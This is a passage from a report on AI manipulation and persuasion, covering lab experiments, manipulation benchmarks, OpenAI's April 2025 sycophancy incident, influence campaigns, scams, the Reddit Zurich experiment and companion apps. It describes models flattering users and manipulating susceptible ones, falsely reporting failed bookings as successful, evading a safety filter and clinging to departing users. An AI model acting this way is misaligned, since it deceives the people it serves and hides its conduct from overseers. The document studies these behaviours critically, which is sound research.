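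These results show that a company cannot test a chatbot on Americans and assume that the figures will hold in India. They do not show that Indians are easier to manipulate. Akbulut and colleagues combined the conditions for these comparisons, so the results partly reflect how readily people in each country sign petitions or part with a bonus, whatever they have just read. The policies, funds and bonuses also differed between the countries.

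### A hidden goal may be enough

A smaller trial used a similar design but added an impartial chatbot. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. For the tracker, the harmful options were a probable scam, one beyond the person's budget, and a cheap one with a costly subscription.

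One version of GPT-4o tried to help. A second had a hidden objective and scored points for steering people to a particular bad option. A third had the same objective and a catalogue of psychological tactics. On the emotional problems, 12.8% of choices shifted to a harmful option after talking to the helpful chatbot, 42.3% with the hidden objective, and 41.5% when the chatbot also had the catalogue. On the financial problems, the two manipulative chatbots both produced harmful shifts about 60% of the time. (The article gives two figures for the helpful one, 28.3% and 35.8%.)

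The tactics may even have made the chatbot's hidden motive easier to notice. In the financial problems, 28.9% of people who used the version with the catalogue mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those who used the version without it. But the simpler chatbot was not limited to argument, because its instructions told it to consider each person's vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy. Sabour and colleagues therefore show that adding a list of tactics to those instructions made little difference, not that a chatbot with a bad goal would do as much damage by argument alone.

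Hiding the chatbot's goal may not make it much more persuasive either. In the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues warned one group that the chatbot would promote some titles, and labelled those titles "Sponsored". In that group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, not clearly fewer than the 61.2% who chose one without a warning. Telling the chatbot to conceal its purpose made it less persuasive, perhaps because it had to hold back. People seem to have followed the recommendations because the books sounded appealing, whether or not they knew the books were sponsored.

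If manipulative tactics add little, software that counts them should be poor at predicting how much people's beliefs change. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues tested this in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) with 1,035 people in the US and the UK who asked a chatbot for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. Some of the chatbots had hidden goals, which could be harmful or kind. For example, a chatbot might offer itself to a lonely user as a constant companion, or help the user find support without becoming dependent on the chatbot. The researchers scored the transcripts with four existing methods of detecting manipulation, and none of the scores tracked how much people's beliefs changed. Language models that predicted the change directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, though some consistently guessed too high and others too low.

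### When lying helps

Among manipulative tactics, deception has the strongest case for being effective. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (first released as *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

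An ordinary version of GPT-4o that was allowed to lie raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when arguing for a theory, and lowered it by 12.9 points when arguing against one. In a further experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments. It was still about as effective at arguing against the theories, lowering belief by 11.0 points, but it raised belief by only 4.6 points when arguing for them.

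Lying did not help the side that had the facts, but it made the other side more than twice as persuasive. This suggests that a chatbot gains from lying mainly when it has too few good facts. That helps to explain why Hackenburg and colleagues found that invented information gave a model no advantage on British policies, where both sides have real evidence to offer.

Part of the drop came from refusals. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to defend a conspiracy truthfully, it did not, and it often argued the opposite. Even when it complied, it had only 64% of the ordinary model's effect. That effect is still troubling, because just 5.9% of the model's claims were clearly false. It persuaded people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context.

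When the chatbot was allowed to lie, people gave it higher ratings for strong arguments and new information if it was promoting a conspiracy theory than if it was debunking one. Yet debunking was more likely to cause very large changes in belief. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, 16% of people moved at least 40 points away from a theory, while 7% moved that far towards one.

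An older experiment found that misleading explanations persuaded people more than honest ones. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that 1,192 people rated news headlines before and after reading explanations by GPT-3, an early language model, of why each was true or false. The explanations were short, and people could not ask questions. People are also fairly good at recognising false headlines, so their ratings often had less room to improve after an honest explanation.

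The quiz that Liu and colleagues ran has the same problem of starting points. People chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. But people working alone already got most answers right, so this gap overstates the advantage of arguing for the truth. Relative to that baseline, Claude moved people at least as far by misleading them as by helping them.

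### What follows for the rival views

Some people think manipulation wrongs its target by its method, so an attempt can be wrong even if it fails, much as a lie is wrong even if nobody believes it. Akbulut and colleagues take this position and treat the rate of cues as a measure of process harm, whether or not people's beliefs change. On that view, the chatbot that used cues in 30.3% of its replies behaved much worse than the other, and the fact that just as many people signed the petition doesn't change that.

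El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, on which the experiment draws, is harder to apply to failed attempts because it covers only messages that are likely to have an effect. If appeals to guilt put people off, many of them would no longer count as manipulation. Defenders of the view would then have to decide whether manipulation is wrong because the attempt is disrespectful or because it damages a person's thinking. Counting cues measures disrespect reasonably well, but measuring the damage requires evidence about how people reasoned, which neither petitions nor ratings provide.

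One way to look for such damage is to tell people what happened and ask whether they stand by their choice. Salvi and colleagues let people exchange their book for $1, both before and after revealing which titles were sponsored. At first, between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book. The revelation lowered that share by about five percentage points among those the chatbot had tried to persuade, and by about one point among those who had used the search page. Most people who had wanted the book still wanted it, which counts against the idea that the chatbot had overridden their judgment, though a few evidently felt used.

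Both chatbots that Akbulut and colleagues tested would probably count as manipulative on Klenk's account, because each chose its words to influence people and not to show them the reasons on both sides. That would make the small difference between them less puzzling, but it would also mean that the experiment has no conversation without manipulation to compare them with.

Those who judge by outcomes cannot say which chatbot did more harm either. The researchers assigned each chatbot's side at random and invented the funds and supplements, so nobody knows what a fully informed person would have chosen, and Tarsney's test depends on knowing that. Each scenario that Sabour and colleagues wrote did have a best option, and there the hidden objective caused nearly all the harm. A regulator who cared only about results would therefore gain little by banning guilt trips and false deadlines while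 leaving companies free to choose what their chatbots secretly promote, and a company could give up all eight cues and lose few sales.

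## Whether models manipulate without being told to

A model can learn to manipulate people without being asked, because developers train models to win approval, and manipulation sometimes wins it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with simulated users, and a milder version of the problem reached ChatGPT's real users in April 2025. It is less clear how often finished models manipulate people in ordinary use, because most tests give the model a goal, and some explicitly ask it to persuade or manipulate.

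### How approval becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to write the kinds of replies that earn high ratings. Suppose a company takes its ratings from users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In the case of Ruth's question about her friend's café, training would go roughly like this:

1. Many users ask whether to invest in a friend's business. The model chooses its words partly at random, so some replies are candid and others flattering.
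2. More users click thumbs-up on the flattering replies.
3. The company converts the clicks into a reward, for example 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval.
4. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the rewarded kind of reply more likely.
5. The company repeats the process with the adjusted model. Flattery is now more common, and if the model happens to write something even more flattering that users like, the next round will reinforce that too.

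Nobody ever checks the café's accounts. This does no harm if users approve only of good advice, but Williams and colleagues give several reasons why users may also approve of bad advice. People like replies that support what they already think. They rate a reply immediately, long before the advice has made or lost the café any money. They also can't see everything a chatbot does, and a few may reward harmful replies on purpose.

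Companies usually combine approval with other rewards. OpenAI also considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with its Model Spec (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The effect of users' clicks therefore depends on their weight relative to the other rewards.

### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues started with a small, safety-trained version of Meta's Llama that behaved well in nearly all their tests. Other language models simulated users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on those ratings over several rounds, in four kinds of conversation.

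| Conversation | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants encouragement to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking | Asks for a ticket, but the booking system fails out of the user's sight | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
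| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, one of which is about three times the size of the Llama model.

In this first experiment every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic because many people in therapy value hearing a difficult truth. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy training with a mixture of users. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background details and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. In the main version, the details suggested that a susceptible user was gullible or too reliant on the chatbot, but the result did not depend on that clue.

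An invented example shows why such a small group matters. Suppose 100 people tell a chatbot about a temptation, and two of them are susceptible. Each of the other 98 has a 70% chance of approving of a candid reply and a 30% chance of approving of an encouraging one. For the two susceptible people, the chances are 40% and 90%.

| Behaviour | Expected approvals from the 98 | Expected approvals from the 2 | Total |
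|---|---|---|---|
| Candid with everyone | 68.6 | 0.8 | 69.4 |
| Encouraging to everyone | 29.4 | 1.8 | 31.2 |
| Candid with the 98, encouraging to the 2 | 68.6 | 1.8 | 70.4 |

Singling out the susceptible pair gains only one approval per hundred conversations, but that is enough for training to reinforce it. A developer who looked only at average approval would see a slight improvement, and one who read ten conversations at random would probably find nothing wrong.

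### Why the obvious remedies failed

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing ordinary safety training into each round, did little to reduce the harm, even when safety examples made up three quarters of the data.

The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before the trained model could learn from them. This helped more, but in the booking conversations the model learned to discourage users instead of lying about tickets. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed many of these replies because a single question about the weather looks harmless. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter caught most of the harmful replies, but the model still learned bad behaviour from the borderline cases that remained.

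Standard tests did not reveal the problem either. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxic language, and the model that targeted 2% of users showed no difference. Extra safety training improved the scores but did little to reduce the harmful therapy advice, so a developer relying on these tests might have thought the training had worked.

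The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes proposed to deceive people for their own benefit. This looks like the planning that Carroll and colleagues would accept as a sign of intent. But Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it actually produces a reply, so it is still unclear whether the model intended to manipulate.

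The experiment's main weakness is that no real person rated anything. Williams and colleagues point to a separate experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead real raters about whether the models' answers were correct. Paid raters may be safer than users in one respect, because a model usually knows nothing about them and so cannot exploit their particular weaknesses. The conversations in the Williams experiment were also only one or two exchanges long, and attempts to train over up to ten steps were too unstable to show whether longer relationships would make the manipulation worse.

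### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI later said the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's first explanation, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later it added that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the flattery worse.

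Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was "slightly off", but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and trusted the users' response. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it measured approval, which the new reward had trained the model to win. OpenAI later added tests for sycophancy and said it would hold back a model over problems with its behaviour even if users liked it.

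The episode is good evidence that training on approval can distort a chatbot used by millions of people. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it had made several changes at once, so nobody can tell how much the clicks contributed. OpenAI also didn't establish how the flattery affected users, such as whether anyone quit a job or stopped taking medicine because of it. The flattery was easy to notice because it was widespread. If ChatGPT had flattered only the most susceptible 2% of its users, as the model in the experiment did, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out.

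### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

A sycophantic model gives way to the user, but GPT-4 more often held its position in a study at Boston Consulting Group, reported in *GenAI as a Power Persuader* by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg, Hila Lifshitz and colleagues. The study involved 244 consultants, according to Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026). Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes what happened when 72 consultants tried to check GPT-4's work while using it to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers analysed all 4,339 of these consultants' prompts.

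When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first gave more statistics to support it. If they persisted, it apologised, praised them and assured them of its efforts, but kept its conclusion. If they still objected, it used a wider range of tactics, stressing its credibility, restating its logic and building rapport. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". They conclude that having a person check an AI system's work is a weaker safeguard than companies assume, because the checking prompts more persuasion.

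Stephen Downes, a critic of the study, points out that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. A business student might also defend a recommendation against a professor. Some of the tactics may also be misclassified. Many consultants had asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify its advice, so they may have wanted more data. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, relevant and accurate figures would be rational persuasion, however many the model supplied. The apologies and praise are more suspicious, since they gave the consultants no reason to accept the recommendation. The most telling comparison would be between GPT-4's responses to correct and incorrect objections, since an honest adviser should give way only to the correct ones.

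In the study, GPT-4 often told the consultants that their assessment was correct while keeping its own conclusion, so the result may conflict less than it seems to with the evidence that chatbots withdraw correct answers when people object. Users may reward both agreement and confident, detailed answers, so training on their approval could lead a model either to withdraw its answer or to keep it. The study did not test this explanation.

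### What the behavioural tests ask of a model

Several research groups have built benchmarks, which are standard sets of prompts or scenarios with a method of scoring the replies. The benchmarks differ most in how strongly they push the model towards manipulation.

In some studies, researchers explicitly request harmful behaviour. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, present the Attempt to Persuade Eval, built at the research organisation FAR.AI. They tell a model to persuade a simulated user of a claim and check whether it tries. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, introduce PersuSafety, which gives models harmful and neutral goals and tests for 15 unethical tactics. Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025), in *ChatbotManip*, asked models to write conversations in which a chatbot manipulates, persuades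 or simply helps a customer or citizen.

Other benchmarks use less direct prompts. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests models for dark patterns, which are designs that steer users against their own intentions. *DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues) extends this work to more models and to Chinese. In *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), models advise simulated users over four exchanges about matters such as shopping, careers and loneliness.

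| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt to Persuade Eval | Argue for one of 600 claims, from the merits of cake to kidnapping | GPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama and Qwen models | Claude 4 Opus tried to persuade in about 30% of cases on the most harmful topics |
| PersuSafety | Pursue one of 472 harmful or 100 neutral goals | 8, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Most models often accepted harmful goals, and models that refused more did not necessarily use fairer tactics |
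| ChatbotManip | Write a conversation with a manipulative, persuasive or helpful chatbot | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B | People saw manipulation in 84%, 75% and 10% of the conversations respectively |
| DarkBench | Answer 660 prompts written to provoke dark patterns | 14, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Dark patterns in 48% of replies |
| DarkBench+ | Answer 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English | Nearly 40, including Claude Opus 4 and o3 | Dark patterns in 28–29% of replies |
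| CogManip | Advise simulated users in 1,000 scenarios | 13, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Four models averaged over 30 points out of a possible 150 |

### Asking for persuasion, asking for help

ChatbotManip suggests that asking a model to persuade produces nearly as much manipulation as asking it to manipulate. In the persuasive conversations, raters most often noticed gaslighting (56%), followed by appeals to fear (27%) and guilt (26%). This supports Jones and Bergen's suspicion that a model told to change someone's opinion will mix fair and unfair methods. But Contro and colleagues had each model write both sides of the conversation, so the results may show how a model portrays a persuasive chatbot rather than how it would treat a customer. Raters also agreed only weakly about which conversations contained gaslighting.

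Using PersuSafety, Liu, Xu and colleagues found that models used unethical tactics even for ethically neutral goals. They scored each tactic from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present). When they told Claude 3.5 Sonnet about a simulated user's weaknesses, its score for manipulative emotional appeals in pursuit of neutral goals rose from 1.29 to 1.77, and its score for guilt-tripping rose from 0.70 to 1.28. The model had not been asked to use these tactics, so this is some evidence of unprompted manipulation, though it did have a goal to reach.

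Claude 3.5 Sonnet also refused more harmful tasks than any other model in the test, but when it accepted one, it used more unethical tactics than most. Safety training may teach a model to recognise a forbidden request without teaching it to persuade fairly. However, the comparison is not entirely even, because each model's tactics were scored only on the tasks it accepted, and a model that refuses most tasks is scored on a smaller and probably unusual set.

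External pressure made less difference. Time pressure or penalties for failure raised GPT-4o's average score on neutral goals from 0.24 to 0.29. Liu, Xu and colleagues report a 45% increase for simulated users who disliked conflict, but the score rose only from 0.22 to 0.32 on the two-point scale.

The Attempt to Persuade Eval measures whether a model is willing to attempt persuasion, regardless of whether it succeeds. Kowal and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a failed attempt may still create doubt, that even rare successes matter when the aim is to recruit terrorists, and that the test doesn't expose real people to the arguments. After they reported their findings to Google, the latest version of Gemini 2.5 was at least 50 percentage points less willing to argue for extreme positions. People can also remove a model's safeguards, so a refusal rate applies only to the version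 tested.

A model that argues for kidnapping because someone told it to is complying with a harmful request. That matters for misuse, but it is weak evidence of whether the model would manipulate Ruth if she asked for help with her savings.

### Prompts that give the model no goal

DarkBench comes closer to ordinary use because it doesn't tell the model to influence anyone. But Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke dark patterns, so the average rate of 48% doesn't mean that about half of ordinary replies contain one. Their definition of dark patterns is also broader than manipulation. It includes writing harmful material on request, which is obedience, and "sneaking", or changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it, which may be a mistake. Without those two categories, the average falls to about 39%. About half of the remaining cases are "user retention", or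 attempts to befriend the user, which appeared in 77% of replies to prompts designed to elicit it.

The lower rate in DarkBench+ may not mean that newer models behave better, because the two benchmarks used different prompts and categories, and Liu, Jing and colleagues left out conversations that a model's content filter had refused. User retention hardly changed, at 72% in Chinese and 75% in English. The differences between models are more informative because all of them answered the same questions. In English, Claude Opus 4 produced dark patterns in about 12% of replies and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 in about 44%. Models that reason at length before answering were not consistently better.

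CogManip includes the most recent models, but its scores are hard to interpret. Each scenario gives the model a private instruction that sets its main objective, so the model's behaviour is not entirely unprompted. The judge also reads the model's private reasoning, so it may count a tactic that never reached the user. Strategic sandbagging, one of the 15 tactics, was associated with greater resistance in the simulated users, whereas one would expect manipulation to reduce resistance. Yue and colleagues suggest that higher scores on such tactics may sometimes reflect cautious wording.

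They also changed the instructions for two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4. When they told DeepSeek-V3.2 to keep users talking, increase their dependence or steer them toward a particular option, its score for encouraging dependence rose by 0.70 points out of 10. When they told it to respect users' autonomy, the score fell by 1.41. Neither instruction made much difference to how well simulated users resisted GPT-5.4. Four of the five most generally capable models also had the highest manipulation scores, and GPT-5.4 was the exception. This suggests that a capable model need not be manipulative, and that developers' choices affect how manipulative a model is.

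The judge found no case of a model doubling down on a false claim in the 13,000 main conversations, which is surprising given the consultants' experience with GPT-4. Newer models may have improved, or simulated users may press less hard than consultants do. The judge may also have been looking for flat denial and overlooked cases where a model apologised and then repeated its conclusion.

### How much sycophancy the tests find

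Sycophancy was the rarest of the six dark patterns in DarkBench, appearing in 13% of the relevant replies on average, from 1% for Claude 3 Opus to 32% for Mistral 7B. GPT-4o scored 16%, but it was tested before its April 2025 update, so a reassuring result for one version may not hold for the next.

Yue and colleagues found much more of it. Sycophantic feedback, such as overpraising a user's plan, was one of the three most common tactics, with an average score above 3 out of 10. It correlated fairly weakly with how well simulated users kept to their own judgment (−0.33, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), compared with −0.81 for emotional blackmail. Flattery may therefore do less immediate damage than coercive tactics, but four exchanges are too few to show what months of praise would do. The same model, GPT-4o, also played the users and judged the conversations, so the correlations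 may partly reflect the model's assumptions about how manipulation works.

### Simulated users and fallible judges

Language models that play users are cheap, and using them spares people from exposure to threats and emotional blackmail. But they may give in more easily than people do, or in different ways, and the model being tested may treat them differently from people. In the experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, the chatbot given only a hidden goal used manipulative cues more than twice as often with simulated users as with people (8.8%). Tests with simulated users may therefore overstate how often a model would manipulate real ones. They could also understate it in products built to hold people's attention, such as companion apps. For the apps it covers, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) reports emotional manipulation in an average of 37.4% of replies to users who were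 leaving.

AI judges are another source of error. Kran and colleagues used three and found signs that Gemini was more lenient than the other two when Gemini models favoured their own brand. The judge in PersuSafety was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was also one of the models tested. People who checked its decisions found 92.6% of them accurate.

That accuracy is good enough when manipulation is common, but not when it is rare. Suppose a judge is right 92.6% of the time about both manipulative and innocent conversations, and 20 out of 1,000 ordinary conversations are manipulative. The judge will correctly flag about 19 of them, but also about 73 of the 980 innocent ones. The measured rate will be about 9% instead of 2%, and about four out of five flagged conversations will be innocent. A large difference between two models scored by the same judge can still be meaningful, but a low measured rate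 of manipulation in ordinary use could be mostly the judge's mistakes unless people have checked a sample of its decisions.

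## What has happened outside the laboratory

Showing that people use language models to manipulate others is easier than showing that the manipulation works. An investigator can document a fake news site or a romance scam, but rarely knows what its targets would have believed or done without it. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues found only limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation was widespread in the real world, or that it worked better than material written by people. Many more examples have appeared since then, but few measurements of their effects.

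### Influence campaigns

Most public evidence about AI in covert propaganda comes from the companies whose models the propagandists used. OpenAI rates the campaigns it finds on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far material spreads beyond the accounts that first posted it. Category One material stays on one platform, Category Three material appears on several and shows some signs of reaching real audiences, and Category Four material reaches the mainstream media. The table gives ratings from three 2026 OpenAI reports: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*.

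| Campaign | What the operators made with ChatGPT | Reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two networks from China | Comments and images blaming data centres for high electricity bills or attacking American tariffs | Little or no engagement with most posts | One |
| A supposed research institute promoted from Russia | Social media posts advertising the institute | Few views for typical posts; 10,000–20,000 followers for most of the related Telegram channels | Low Three |
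| A network defending an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina | Articles and comments | Single-digit engagement with typical Facebook posts; some articles in regional news outlets | Low Four |
| A Russian account writing about African politics | Social media posts, and articles under the name of an academic who seems not to exist | About 3,000 followers for one Facebook page and almost none for three others; articles on African news sites | Low Four |

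The two campaigns in Category Four reached that category through news outlets, while their own pages attracted hardly anyone. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw the same pattern in the campaigns it exposed in October. Iranian operators invented seven authors, used ChatGPT to pitch and polish their articles, and placed almost 100 of them in small outlets around the world. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled to write so convincingly a few years ago, so AI probably improved the writing as well as saving time.

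AI contributed much less to the campaign that OpenAI considers the widest-reaching it has found. Its Russian operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. They claimed to have posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Polish news site reported on one event, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on Bandera's admirers.

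The quality of the text may also matter less than who posts it. In another Russian network, some posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI thinks the popularity of the accounts was probably one of the main reasons. This supports Simon and Altay's argument that attention is scarcer than content.

Other companies describe growing use without much evidence of reach. Anthropic found an influence-for-hire service that used Claude to decide when its fake accounts should comment on, like or share other people's posts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists influence operations as one of seven kinds of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google* reports that Google's researchers had not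 seen influence operators gain any capability that fundamentally changed the threat. By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a move towards "industrial-scale" use of generative models by attackers of all kinds, including hackers. The two Google findings are compatible because more use does not imply more influence.

These reports cover only the misuse that each company detects on its own models. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT's help. Those status reports also described at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Much of the evidence comes from operators who want to impress their superiors, and some of the Russians took credit for events they had not caused.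 Even an accurate Breakout rating measures how far a story spread, not how many people believed it.

Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that AI generated only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media. This is evidence against the idea that AI has flooded these platforms with falsehoods, but the estimate depends on someone noticing both that a post was misleading and that AI had made it.

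### Fraud

Fraud has more identifiable victims than propaganda does. OpenAI divides a typical scam into a "ping" that makes contact, a "zing" that stirs up emotion and a "sting" that takes the money. One operation, very likely based in Cambodia, advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men who had shown an interest in golf, yachts or fine dining. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to the messaging app Telegram. There, human operators used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing him to complete "missions", each costing more than the last. The scammers also had ChatGPT produce daily reports listing how much they hoped to extract from each victim at the end.

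OpenAI thinks the operation was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers' own messages suggested they were taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

Another group posed as law firms and offered to recover fraud victims' lost money. The FBI has warned the public about this scam, which often targets older people. The group used ChatGPT to produce fake credentials, but most often to translate messages to and from victims. AI may have helped the scammers mainly by letting them reach people whose language they did not speak, rather than by being unusually persuasive.

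AI-assisted fraud is well documented, and some victims have lost thousands of dollars, but nobody knows how much less they would have lost without AI. Romance scams are much older than language models, so a victim's loss doesn't show how much AI added to it. Few statistics could settle the question, and Bengio and colleagues point out that people and institutions often don't report fraud because they are embarrassed or fear further harm.

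### The Reddit experiment

The most direct test of AI persuasion on an ordinary website caused a scandal. In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it, revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly experimented on its members. Over several months, the researchers had posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models. Some of their accounts used false identities, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

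Forum members award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. In a draft summary, the researchers compared how often different kinds of comment earned a delta.

| Comments | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI, personalised using the person's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% |
| AI, without personal information | 17% |
| AI trained on comments that had earned deltas before | 9% |
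| Human baseline | About 3% |

The members were not paid, had chosen the topic themselves and did not know they were talking to an AI, so this study comes closer to ordinary life than any survey experiment. As Hackenburg and colleagues also found, personalisation added very little, and training a model to imitate successful persuaders did not help.

The gap between AI and people is harder to interpret. The human baseline includes hurried, low-effort comments. A delta records what someone was willing to say in public, and people who post on this forum have already asked to be challenged. Because of the invented identities, a member may also have been persuaded by what looked like a survivor's testimony rather than by an argument. The researchers decided not to publish the work, so these questions have no full answer.

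The moderators objected mainly that nobody had consented. The forum's rules also required people to disclose comments written by AI. The researchers replied that asking for consent would have made the test unrealistic, that they had checked every comment for harmful content, and that the public needed to know what such systems could do. But one of their prompts falsely told the model that the users had consented. A university ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning.

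On Susser and colleagues' view, the experiment wronged the members even if every change of mind was for the better, because the researchers hid an influence that people would have wanted to take into account. Someone who judges only by outcomes would have to weigh any harm against the value of the knowledge. The episode also helps explain why field evidence is scarce, since the secrecy that made the experiment realistic also made it objectionable.

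### Companion apps

Companion apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support, and many earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, by Julian De Freitas and two colleagues, examines what these apps do when a user says goodbye. The researchers tested six popular apps 200 times each. In each test, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and classified the app's reply.

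| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average of 37.4% reported earlier excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion, hinted at something interesting still to come, or described the companion grabbing the user's arm.

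No real user wrote these messages, which *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* calls "real farewells", so the audit measures how the apps respond to a goodbye, not how often people receive such responses. In three other sets of conversations, all with real people, only 12–23% contained a goodbye, although the share exceeded half in the longest ones. Most conversations would therefore contain no manipulative reply to a goodbye, even in the worst of these apps, and the heaviest users would probably see the most of them.

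The audit does not establish that any company wrote these replies on purpose. Some of the apps let users create characters, and a model playing a jealous lover may produce clinging replies because they suit the role. But the audit found no such replies from Flourish, which shows that a companion app can respond politely to a goodbye, and a company that profits from longer sessions has little reason to remove the clinging replies.

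De Freitas and colleagues tested the tactics by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When the companion replied with a polite farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average. When it wrote that it wanted to say one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.2. With the other tactics, they stayed for 42 to 63 seconds.

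These multiples are large because the starting number was very small, and even the best tactic gained less than a minute and a half. Curiosity explained the effect of the "one more thing" message, while the other tactics worked partly by making people angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Among those who kept writing after a manipulative message, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many apologised or reassured the chatbot. In a further experiment, the tactics made people more likely to say that they would stop using the app, so a company that uses these tactics could lose customers. None of the experiments followed people over weeks of use, when attachment might make an appeal to guilt more effective.

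### Deaths and lawsuits

The most serious allegations concern people who killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.ai over the death of her 14-year-old son, alleging that its chatbot had drawn him into an emotional and sexualised relationship and had not responded properly when he wrote about suicide. In January 2026 the company and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle her case and several others. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied causing his death.

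Nobody disputes that both boys had talked to chatbots at length before they died, but whether the chatbots caused the deaths is disputed, and a settlement does not decide that question. Bengio and colleagues also mention users with delusions and strong emotional dependence, and describe investigations into such incidents as ongoing.

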